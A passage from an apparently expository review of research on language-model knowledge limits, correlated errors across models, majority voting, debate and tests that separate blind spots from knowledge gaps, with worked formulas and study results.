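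The gap in the table also partly reflects missing information, because the human forecasters could follow the news while a question was open, while the models received only its title and background. A search can supply that information, and Spiro cites earlier work in which systems that searched came close to human accuracy. All three models are now old. In Metaculus's own tournaments in 2024 and 2025, AI forecasters improved steadily but remained behind the best people.

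To test their claim, Kimuya and colleagues short-circuited a power supply through diodes, which conduct mainly in one direction, and measured the voltage and current. They then had a language model write a program to generate data for the same circuit, once from basic details and once from the full experimental procedure.

The generated data were clearly artificial. In real measurements, separate errors in voltage and current leave a small mismatch with the equation that links them to resistance. The mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the experiment and 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms in the generated data, small enough to be a computer's rounding error. The version with full instructions also stayed below 0.3 volts, where the circuit behaves simply, and missed the range that made the experiment interesting.

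This is good evidence against substituting invented data for measurements, but much weaker evidence of a limit on all language models, since it concerns one circuit. A program that added realistic noise and used a better equation for the diodes would have avoided some of these faults, and next-token prediction does not prevent a model from writing one.

*InquiTree* (2026) tested AI agents more broadly, on research problems from 30 scientific papers. The agents did worse on papers published after their models' training cutoffs than on earlier ones. This comparison cannot fully isolate the effect of memory, because the later papers may have been harder and some of the cutoff dates were estimates.

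### Models that have read only old text

Researchers can also train a model on text from before a chosen year and test it on what came later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM, and compares it with other models that have early cutoff dates on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The paper measures how many bits are needed to encode a description of each event using a model's predictions. More surprising descriptions need more bits. For these models, the number of bits began to rise around their cutoff dates and reached a higher level afterwards.

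That is expected, since no earlier text could reveal these events. In this test, a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that the training data includes later text. Such leaks are a problem in practice. According to the description of *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 included some text from after 1900, so its developers trained a separate version without it.

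Scientific discoveries may be easier to anticipate than historical events. Nobody could have deduced the date of the 1918 armistice from text published by 1913, but much of the evidence behind special relativity was in print by 1900. A model trained only on text up to 1900 might in principle connect existing results to reach the theory, as the unit-distance model did for its own problem. Testing this requires a capable model, and the supply of old text is limited. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers believed it was the largest model of this kind. If a model of that size trained on text up to 1900 failed to find relativity, the cause might be its size rather than its lack of later text.

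### True views that the texts outweigh

Sometimes the training text contains the right answer, but most documents support another one. The majority voting that cancels independent errors then removes the right answer too. A model that always gives the majority expert view may be right on most disputed questions, but it is wrong whenever that view later proves wrong.

Siding with the majority is often reasonable. In 2025, a good answer to a question about ω would have been that many experts expected it to be 2 but nobody had proved it. Stating 2 as a fact would have been a mistake even then, and it would have been useful to mention Aaronson's doubts.

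Spiro found weak evidence that models absorb prevailing opinion along with its errors. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models' average errors across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters. But five data points are too few to settle the matter, and the correlation disappeared in the smaller set of questions resolved later.

*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) measured how improbable a model rated papers published after its training cutoff. It used perplexity, the inverse of the average probability a model gives each token. In one abstract, the phrase "distortions-sensitive" had a perplexity of about 555,000. The study links high perplexity to transformative work. A journal that used a model's probabilities to screen papers might therefore reject some of the most important ones. But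 perplexity measures wording, so an awkward phrase can score high even if its idea is ordinary.

How well an answer fits established principles also depends on which texts supply those principles. *The Coherence Principle* (2026), which is about physical theories, considers how general relativity would have fared if physicists had judged it this way. It would have fitted the physics of 1900 very badly, but it would have fitted special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, better than Newton's theory of gravity did. A model trained on a century of Newtonian textbooks and a few recent papers could underrate general relativity, because the older physics would make up far more of its training text.

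These findings make it plausible that models would miss many reversals, but they do not measure how many. Researchers could test this directly by asking models about disputes that scientists settled after the training text ended. The test would have to include disputes that the majority won, because otherwise a model that always disagreed with experts would score well. The mathematical results cannot replace this test, because OpenAI asked its models to solve problems, not to say which side of a dispute they believed.

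### What remains of the strong claim

Language models found the value of ω and the answer to Erdős's question, although neither was in any training text and both contradicted what most experts expected. Models can therefore do more than repeat or average their training texts.

A defender of Kimuya and colleagues could reply that the proofs use known mathematics and so lie within the range of the training examples. The number theory in the unit-distance proof partly supports this reply. But if that range includes every consequence of known mathematics, it also includes most of what human mathematicians discover, and their claim no longer describes a weakness specific to language models.

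Next-token prediction has no general way to tell a correct minority view from a mistaken one if both are equally rare in the training text. Some subjects have an external check, meaning a test that does not rely on a model's opinion. A proof checker can separate the two views in hours, and a laboratory can do so in months. There may never be a decisive test for the causes of a war or the effects of a policy over 50 years. Without one, developers must rely on human judges, who may share the majority's mistake.

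Even on these questions, a model can do more than count documents. It can compare arguments, find a contradiction or draw on a neglected source. Skills it learned on checkable problems may also help, but researchers will find it hard to measure how much, because they have no settled answers to compare with the model's.

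## Why asking again, or asking other models, may repeat the error

A user without an external check can ask one model the same question several times, or ask several models, and go with the most common answer. Condorcet's theorem applies to such a vote only if the voters make their mistakes independently. Models that learned from much the same documents may not, and mistakes in repeated answers from one model are even less likely to be independent.

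### The effective number of votes

Suppose that N answers have errors with the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two answers have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)r]. With n independent answers, it would be σ²/n. Setting these equal gives the number of independent answers that would be as precise as the N correlated ones:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

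N answers count as N independent answers if their correlation, r, is 0, but as only one if r is 1. In an example from Nitarach's *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts at a problem count as 2.6 when their correlation is 0.3. Adding more attempts soon makes little difference, because the effective number approaches 1/r. At a correlation of 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), even a thousand answers count as only about ten.

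Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this correlation with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 problems from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate that was ten times too high had an error of 1. Across the problems, the correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 if they came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different models. Thirty answers are therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent answers if they come from one model and 1.65 if they come from different models.

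When one of these models answered the same problem repeatedly, its estimates varied a little around a value that was usually wrong. Averaging them removed the variation but left the rest of the error. For the median model, averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the estimates had scattered evenly around the truth, as the guesses about Galton's ox nearly did, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

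All 15 models shared one pattern of error, overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones. This pattern explained only 17% of the repeated error in the median model, and different models still tended to err in the same direction on the same problems. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not determine whether the cause was similar training text or something about the problems. They also ran the models with extended reasoning off, so current reasoning models might behave differently.

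More recent models can share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. They made ten judges from five small models by giving each model two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges.

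The effective number of votes measures how much noise remains in an average, so it does not predict how often the majority will be right. Hossain and colleagues also formed a panel of 11 judges from leading and small models. The panel counted as 3.8 votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding the small models made the errors more independent but lowered the quality of the votes.

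The average correlation between models' errors also does not determine how often all the models fail at once, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves. Suppose models A, B and C are each wrong on half of the questions. In the first case, all three are wrong on one quarter of the questions, and a different model is wrong alone on each of the other quarters. In the second case, none is wrong on one quarter, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other quarters. In both cases, any two models are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the correlation is zero, but all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

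### A poll on yes-or-no questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling makes answers more truthful. They used five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and 335 questions with two possible answers. The questions tested general facts, common sense and events after the models' training, and 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level problems. Each model answered each question 25 times at a given temperature, so a poll of all five had 125 votes.

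The group compared five ways of choosing an answer:

- take the majority answer;
- take the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- weight each vote by its stated confidence;
- weight each vote by how popular the model expected its answer to be;
- take the answer that was more popular than the models had predicted.

No rule consistently beat a single answer. On the factual questions, taking the majority answer raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 74% to 80%, but left GPT-oss-120B at 80% and Qwen3-235B at 70%. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-oss-120B was right 12% of the time on average, but its majority answer was right 9% of the time and its most confident answer 3%. The question sets were small, with margins of error of up to about ten points for 100 questions and more for 35. The study is therefore good evidence against a large, dependable gain, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

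Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 did little to make the answers more independent. The most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases.

The researchers also gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict. The highest Cohen's kappa for any pair was about 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise from each model's general preference for certain letters. Shared facts cannot explain the remaining agreement, so models evidently also share some habits. The test did not identify those habits, but the models might, for instance, react in the same way to letters that happen to appear in a string.

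### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published the last of the five rules in 2017 as a way to find the truth when most of a crowd is wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that gets more votes than the crowd predicted.

The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% of the crowd to agree. The other 20% know the right answer, but they also know that Philadelphia is more famous, so they expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%, but only 80% say yes. "No" gets 20% of the votes against a predicted 8%, so the rule selects "no" even though most people said yes.

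The rule works only if a minority knows the truth and expects the majority to get it wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of models rarely include such a minority. The models predicted one another's answers much better than they judged whether their own were correct. Repeated answers from one model all draw on the same knowledge, so an occasional dissenting answer may reflect random variation rather than better knowledge.

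On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the answer that was less popular than predicted would have been right 80% of the time, but this isn't a usable method because it did no better than chance on the other sets. The models mostly got the exam's questions wrong, so reversing nearly any signal would have worked. Reversing each model's majority vote, for example, would have scored between 71% and 91%. The paper's appendix reports large gains on this exam from the original rule, which chooses the answer that was more popular than predicted, but the scores it lists for individual models, from 8% to 29%, contradict that.

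*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapts the idea to a single model. The method divides each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare question mark, then picks the answer with the highest ratio. Suppose a model is asked for the seat of the Dutch government and gives "Amsterdam" a probability of 0.5 and "The Hague" 0.3, but after a bare question mark gives them 0.01 and 0.001. The ratios are 50 and 300, so the method picks The Hague. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 24 percentage points with GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, two older families of models. But it requires a list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities.

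*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rule called "inverse surprising popularity" consistently beat standard ways of combining models' answers, including on the MMLU benchmark. Information about expected answers may therefore help a researcher who has studied how a particular group of models behaves. But in the tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, the direction of the signal changed between sets of questions, so a user could not know how to interpret it.

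### Independent models on competition mathematics

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that polling different models can work much better than asking one model repeatedly. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared two ways of choosing among them. One took the most common answer in the 12. The other had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the problem once, without seeing any other solution, and took the answer with the most support among the four.

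| Benchmark | Most common of 12 answers from one model | Choice of the four-model panel | All four give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 33.3% | 40.0% | 0% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7% | 97.2% | 1.4% |
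| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

AIME-2024 has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gain amounts to six of them. It probably wasn't luck, since Liu found the same gain when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions instead. But other members of the panel may simply have been better at mathematics than Qwen. To separate skill from independence, Liu compared votes among several answers from one model with votes among the same number of different models with the same average accuracy. Different models still did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME-2024. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points, so the large advantage appeared only on one small set of problems.

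The models' skill also mattered. When the panel gave its own answer instead of choosing among Qwen's, it scored 70% on AIME-2024. Removing either Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised the score to 77%.

Liu also derived a formula for the probability that all M models give the same wrong answer. Let a be their average accuracy and r the average correlation between their errors. Let s be the shared-answer rate, which is the probability that a model that is wrong gives the particular wrong answer that attracts the others. With k = 1/r − 1, the probability is:

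s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

The first fraction is the probability that one model is wrong. Each later fraction is the probability that another model is wrong, given that all the previous ones were. The term s^M is the probability that they all give the shared wrong answer.

Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then k is about 2.33, and the three fractions are 0.20, 0.44 and 0.57. Their product, 5.0%, is the probability that all three models are wrong, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. With a shared-answer rate of 0.5, the probability that all three give the same wrong answer is 0.5³ × 5.0%, or about 0.6%. With a rate of 0.9, it is 0.9³ × 5.0%, or about 3.7%. This sixfold difference comes entirely from the shared-answer rate, because accuracy and correlation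 are the same in both cases.

The formula assumes one attractive wrong answer per question. This assumption works poorly for MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. The formula predicts a rate of 41% there, but the actual rate was 14%. Liu's fuller version allows several attractive wrong answers and predicts 15.5%. Both versions need a sample of questions with known answers to estimate a, r and s, so they describe a panel's general reliability on a subject and cannot show whether a particular answer is wrong.

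### Why the two studies reached different results

The format of the questions explains part of the difference. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same wrong answer, so the shared-answer rate is 1 and the right answer needs more than half the votes to win. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can be spread over many values. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked for just "yes" or "no", whereas Liu's models worked through each problem in steps, which gave them more chances to make different mistakes.

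Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models failed when tested. This favours questions with a tempting wrong answer, so the exam cannot show how common such questions are. But the selection does not fully explain the low scores. A new model whose errors were unrelated to those of the models used for selection should still get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The five models' majority answers were right on only 9% to 29% of them, which suggests that these models shared many errors with the earlier ones.

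Models can make similar errors even on open-ended questions. The Fermi problems asked for numbers, and the models still erred in the same direction. On competition problems from the MATH benchmark, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models failed a problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. This is compatible with Liu's 0.4% on MATH-500, because Liu counted all problems, including the great majority that the models solved.

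Chen's results need not contradict the explanation based on format, because Chen counted questions that every model got wrong, whether or not the wrong answers matched. In multiple-choice form, at least one model correctly answered each of 79 GPQA questions. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed on ten of them. Open questions are harder partly because models can't eliminate options or guess among them, and with dozens of models, a few lucky guesses are likely on a multiple-choice question. An open format can make it more likely that all the models fail, but it can also make their failure easier to notice, because their answers may differ.

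Liu's GPQA result is harder to classify. Liu describes the questions as multiple choice, but the wrong answers in the paper's case study are numbers and phrases. The panel's four models were graded as giving the same wrong answer to six of 198 questions, but Liu found that two of those answers were correct and the grading software had misread them. In another case, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key had the same quantity per gram. In a clearer shared error, all four answered 2,500 instead of 3,536 when asked how many revolutions a particle makes in an accelerator.

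### Votes compared with the best model

Larger studies confirm that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

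If two models choose at random among three wrong options on a multiple-choice question, they will match a third of the time. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that pairs of models gave the same wrong answer in 42% to 44% of the cases in which both were wrong, about 10 to 12 points above chance. Pairs with related pre-training agreed no more often than other pairs.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one model failed, it overstates their agreement. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not be used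 to identify which one.

The 15 models scored 74.6% on average, and the vote beat 11 of them. A user who didn't know which model was best for Colombian law would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best.

Chen's study of up to 67 models also found it hard to beat the best one by combining models. Chen tested every group of three from a smaller pool of 15. On average, a majority vote scored two points below the group's best member on an easier set of questions and ten points below it on a harder set, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. But among models of similar quality, a vote of three different models beat a vote of three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

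All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500 (5.2%). Any method that picks one of their answers, including any weighted vote, must therefore fail on those problems too.

Voting adds even less when the best models make nearly the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), models judged whether answers were correct. The best three-judge panel, deciding by vote, was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone.

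Changing the prompt is another way to seek independent answers. Nitarach had GPT-oss-120b attempt 50 olympiad-level problems eight times each. With the usual prompt, the majority vote was correct on an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. With four different prompts, each used for two of the eight attempts, it was correct on 38, which is within the normal variation between runs. Nitarach attributes this to errors that were already uncorrelated, but the evidence does not support that explanation, because the formula used to estimate the correlation always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts, whichever attempts succeed.

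### What debate adds

In a debate, models see one another's answers and can revise their own. This can spread a right answer that only some of them found at first, but it can also spread a wrong one.

Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies of a model exchange their Fermi estimates and revise them twice. The spread of the estimates fell by 93%, but their shared error barely changed. Averaging and debate together reduced the error by 2.1% compared with a single answer, using 15 times as many model calls. Models that revised their estimates without seeing any others improved at least as much, so the exchange itself did not make the answers noticeably more accurate.

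In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu found that the outcome of a debate depends heavily on how many members are right at the start. When most of a group began with the right answer to a TruthfulQA question, its final consensus was right 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run. When most began with a wrong answer, it was right 0% to 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 members did not help. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, while their best member scored 71% to 77%.

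Hu explains that it is hard to keep the good revisions and block the bad ones because a revision does harm only if the original answer was right, so the model would need a way to tell whether it was. Hu tested signals such as stated confidence and activity inside the model. The best signal for each model and question set ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. In one example, a model correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but it switched after receiving the opposite answer from three others.

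In the experiments on single revisions, Hu's models saw how many others had chosen each option but not why, so the results show the effect of social pressure better than that of argument. However, in *SLMJury*, no debate was better than its strongest member at judging whether answers were right. A debate is more likely to correct a shared error if someone brings in new information, such as a source document or a calculation that the others can check. Hu also recommends adding evidence before models revise their answers.

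### What agreement and disagreement show

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that they are right when their wrong answers can differ. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both are then right on 72% of questions, both are wrong on 12%, and only one is right on 16%. The table compares a yes-or-no question with an open-ended question on which two wrong answers match one time in ten.

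| | Yes-or-no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 72% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 12% | 1.2% |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 0% | 10.8% |
| Only one right | 16% | 16% |
| Chance that the answer is right if they agree | 86% | 98% |
| Chance that neither is right if they disagree | 0% | 40% |

When two models agree on the yes-or-no question, the chance that their answer is right rises only from 80% to 86%. On the open question, it rises to 98%, because two mistaken models would rarely give the same answer. Agreement on an obscure birthday is informative for the same reason. Two models guessing at random would seldom pick the same date, so they probably both learned it from somewhere, although the source may have been wrong.

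An open question loses this advantage if a popular myth or a famous puzzle leads both models to the same wrong answer. Their agreement then shows that the answer is common or easy to reach, but a reader would see the same agreement if the answer were true. The reliability of agreement also varies greatly by subject. When all four models in Liu's panel agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro.

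When models disagree on a question with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong, unless their replies differ only in wording or units. This gives a reader a reason to look for outside evidence, but not to prefer the minority answer. One of the models may still be right, as at least one of the 15 almost always was on the Colombian law questions.

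## Tests that separate a blind spot from a knowledge gap

When several models give the same wrong answer, they may all lack the fact, or familiar text may lead them all to the same mistake. Researchers have tried to distinguish these causes by rewording questions, sampling many answers, examining models' internal activity and searching their training documents. None of these methods shows the cause directly, and two methods can classify the same error differently.

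### The rephrasing test

The rephrasing test puts the same question to a model in several equivalent wordings. If the model answers any version correctly, it probably had the knowledge it needed. Kim and colleagues developed a detailed version. For each question that a model had answered wrongly, they combined 30 rewordings with three instructions, such as a request for a concise answer, and five sampling settings. They called the error a semantic illusion if at least one combination corrected it, and a confabulation if the model stayed confidently wrong throughout. They used a third label, expressed uncertainty, if no combination produced the right answer but the model expressed doubt at least once.

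The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. They checked that the rewordings contained no hints and did not, on average, make the right answer more probable.

With ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The group then added a fourth instruction that allowed the model to answer "I don't know". Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most of the errors that no rewording fixed, the model expressed uncertainty at least once when given the option, as we would expect if most of them were knowledge gaps. The remaining 4% may include falsehoods that the model learned from its training text, along with guesses for which it never expresses uncertainty.

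The group also found that labels based on about ten rewordings agreed well with those based on all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. The sampling settings had little effect on the labels. Llama's labels agreed across settings 85% of the time, even though its answers had identical wording only 34% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then used the labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or repairing false answers. These methods received only the original wording of each question. The table shows average results for the methods that rely on signs of uncertainty.

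| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 36% | 34% | 23% |
| Errors missed when labels allow for "I don't know" | 36% | 50% | 31% |
| Detected errors repaired | 30% | 4% | 0% |

These detectors worked best when the model already admitted doubt, which is when a reader needs them least. They missed half of the confident errors that the model repeated through every rewording and even when invited to say "I don't know". Methods that drew on outside sources corrected about 20% of confabulations. That is low if the cause is a missing fact, but the researchers point out that outside text helps only if it contains that fact.

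### How many rewordings are enough

For a typical semantic illusion, few wordings work. The median share of rewordings that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If each wording independently has a probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n wordings works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each rewording independently has a 15% chance of producing the right answer, three rewordings will produce it at least once 39% of the time, and ten will do so 80% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 19 rewordings.

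| Share of wordings that work | 3 rewordings | 10 rewordings | 30 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 15% | 39% | 80% | 99% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | almost 100% |

A user who tries three rewordings and gets three wrong answers has therefore learned little. Even ten may be less informative than the middle row suggests, because the share of wordings that work varies between questions. If 5% of wordings work for half of the questions and 25% for the other half, the average is still 15%, but ten rewordings produce at least one right answer only 67% of the time. Rewordings that differ by a word or two are also likely to fail together, so ten of them amount to fewer than ten independent attempts.

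Thirty rewordings may be too few even when they give the same result as ten. If only one wording in a hundred works, both sets will usually miss it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that further rewordings can lead to a confabulation being reclassified as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so they treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how often the model's knowledge is out of reach.

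### Lucky answers and learned falsehoods

A single right answer is enough for the label "semantic illusion", even if the model guessed it. Suppose a model knows nothing about the answer and guesses independently on each of ten wordings of a question. Its chance of being right at least once is 2.7% if the question asks for a birthday, 94% if it offers four options, and 99.9% if it is yes-or-no. Getting at least one right answer on a yes-or-no question is therefore no evidence of knowledge.

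Luck can also affect open questions. A model that chooses at random among six or seven plausible names would be right about 15% of the time, which is close to the median share in the experiment. The full procedure also gives a model many chances to guess, with 450 combinations of 30 rewordings, three instructions and five sampling settings. With 450 independent random guesses at a birthday, a model would have a 71% chance of being right at least once. A model's actual answers are not independent, because it tends to repeat itself, especially at low temperatures. The check for hints does not rule out lucky guesses, because a model can guess correctly without a hint.

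Requiring more successes reduces the effect of luck. On a yes-or-no question, ten random guesses include at least nine right answers only about 1% of the time. But requiring nine would miss every question that a model can answer under only one or two wordings. An open-ended version of the question usually works better, as long as it has many plausible wrong answers.

The opposite mistake is to classify a learned falsehood as a knowledge gap because it survives every rewording. Lin and colleagues found that paraphrasing the TruthfulQA questions barely changed models' scores, so popular myths can survive rewording. Kim and colleagues would call such an error a confabulation, which they attribute to knowledge that is probably absent or inaccessible. But a myth persists because too much text supports the wrong answer, not because there is too little text about the right one, as in a knowledge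 gap.

Whether an error comes from a blind spot or a knowledge gap affects how to fix it. A web search can supply a missing date, but a search about a myth may return more pages that repeat it.

The labels therefore do not match the distinction between a blind spot and a knowledge gap. A semantic illusion may be a blind spot that one wording avoids, a half-learned fact, or a lucky guess. A confabulation may be a knowledge gap or a very persistent blind spot.

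### Errors despite the right knowledge

Another approach is to establish what a model knows before trying to make it fail. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. They concluded that a model had the knowledge if all six answers were right and lacked it if none were. They set aside questions with mixed results, which reduces the effect of luck but excludes many half-learned facts.

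They then took the questions whose answers the models knew and put them into altered prompts. Some prompts asked for factual answers, some had a character ask the question, some described two students taking a hard test, and some began with three wrong answers to other questions. Depending on the model and the prompt, 4% to 24% of the answers became wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for factual and precise answers.

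The researchers tried to correct the errors by instructing the model to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, but only 1% to 3% of those it made without knowing it. The result supports the distinction, but the way the researchers selected the questions made some difference almost inevitable. The errors made despite knowledge came only from questions the model had answered correctly six times out of six, so a small change to the prompt could easily restore the right answer. The other errors came only from questions it had never answered correctly.

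*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested the distinction with a different method, steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Steering should help only if the model already holds the right answer in some form. It reduced errors made despite knowledge by up to 22%, and errors made from lack of knowledge by less than 8%. Correcting an answer this way is good evidence that the model had usable knowledge, but steering can fail simply because the researchers changed the wrong part of the model's activity.

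This later study also divides errors by how certain the model is. If the model lacks the right knowledge but answers confidently, the study classes the error as an "uninformed guess", whether the model invented the answer, such as a birthday, or memorised a falsehood, such as a myth. The rephrasing test can also put these two kinds of error in the same category.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

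The experiments so far treat a model as either having a fact or lacking it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated storage from recall using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training text. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the answer and asked it to continue, or ended the passage with a question about the fact. They counted a fact as stored if, out of eight attempts, more than half of the model's gradable answers in either task were right.

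The recall test consisted of four questions, given without the passage. Two followed the order in which Wikipedia states the fact, and two reversed it. For example, one question might be "Where did the band Oasis play its first gig?" and a reversed one might be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" A model had to answer all four correctly more than half of the time.

A model is much less likely to pass the majority rule by luck than a rule that accepts one success. A model with a 25% chance of guessing correctly on each attempt has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts, but only a 3% chance of being right in more than half of them. It could still pass by luck if it strongly favoured one guess that happened to be right.

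GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The leading models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without extended reasoning and 11% or 12% with it. In models optimised for reasoning, extended reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not otherwise recall, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. An error that disappears when the model reasons at length may therefore come from poor recall rather than a missing fact.

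Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. But it could directly recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts and only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Many apparent knowledge gaps in leading models may therefore be recall failures, at least for facts on Wikipedia. A private person's birthday that appears on no web page would still be a true gap.

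Reversed questions also suggest that a model may recognise an answer it fails to produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the stored facts when asked in the original order and 74% when asked in reverse. When the researchers supplied a list of options, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models. However, a list also makes lucky guesses easier.

Supplying the original passage does more than rephrase the question, because it adds information that can narrow down the answer. The researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess from the context, but their measure may still slightly overestimate how many facts the model has stored.

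Calderon and colleagues also compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. This is compatible with the rephrasing test, in which rewording corrected most of the wrong answers. One wording may work better for some facts and worse for others, leaving the average unchanged.

Kim and colleagues started with questions that a model had already got wrong, so any change could only improve the results. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 15% of the time, whatever the wording. It will usually fail on the first attempt and then, by chance, answer at least one of ten rewordings correctly. To tell whether rewording helps, researchers would need to ask the original question just as many times, under the same instructions and settings, and check whether the model answers the reworded versions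 correctly more often.

### Confidence as a clue to the cause

A model's certainty does not reliably show whether an error comes from a missing fact or from familiar text. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can be certain of a wrong answer despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and for each measure chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the threshold, so models can be certain when they make such errors, but most of the errors were below it.

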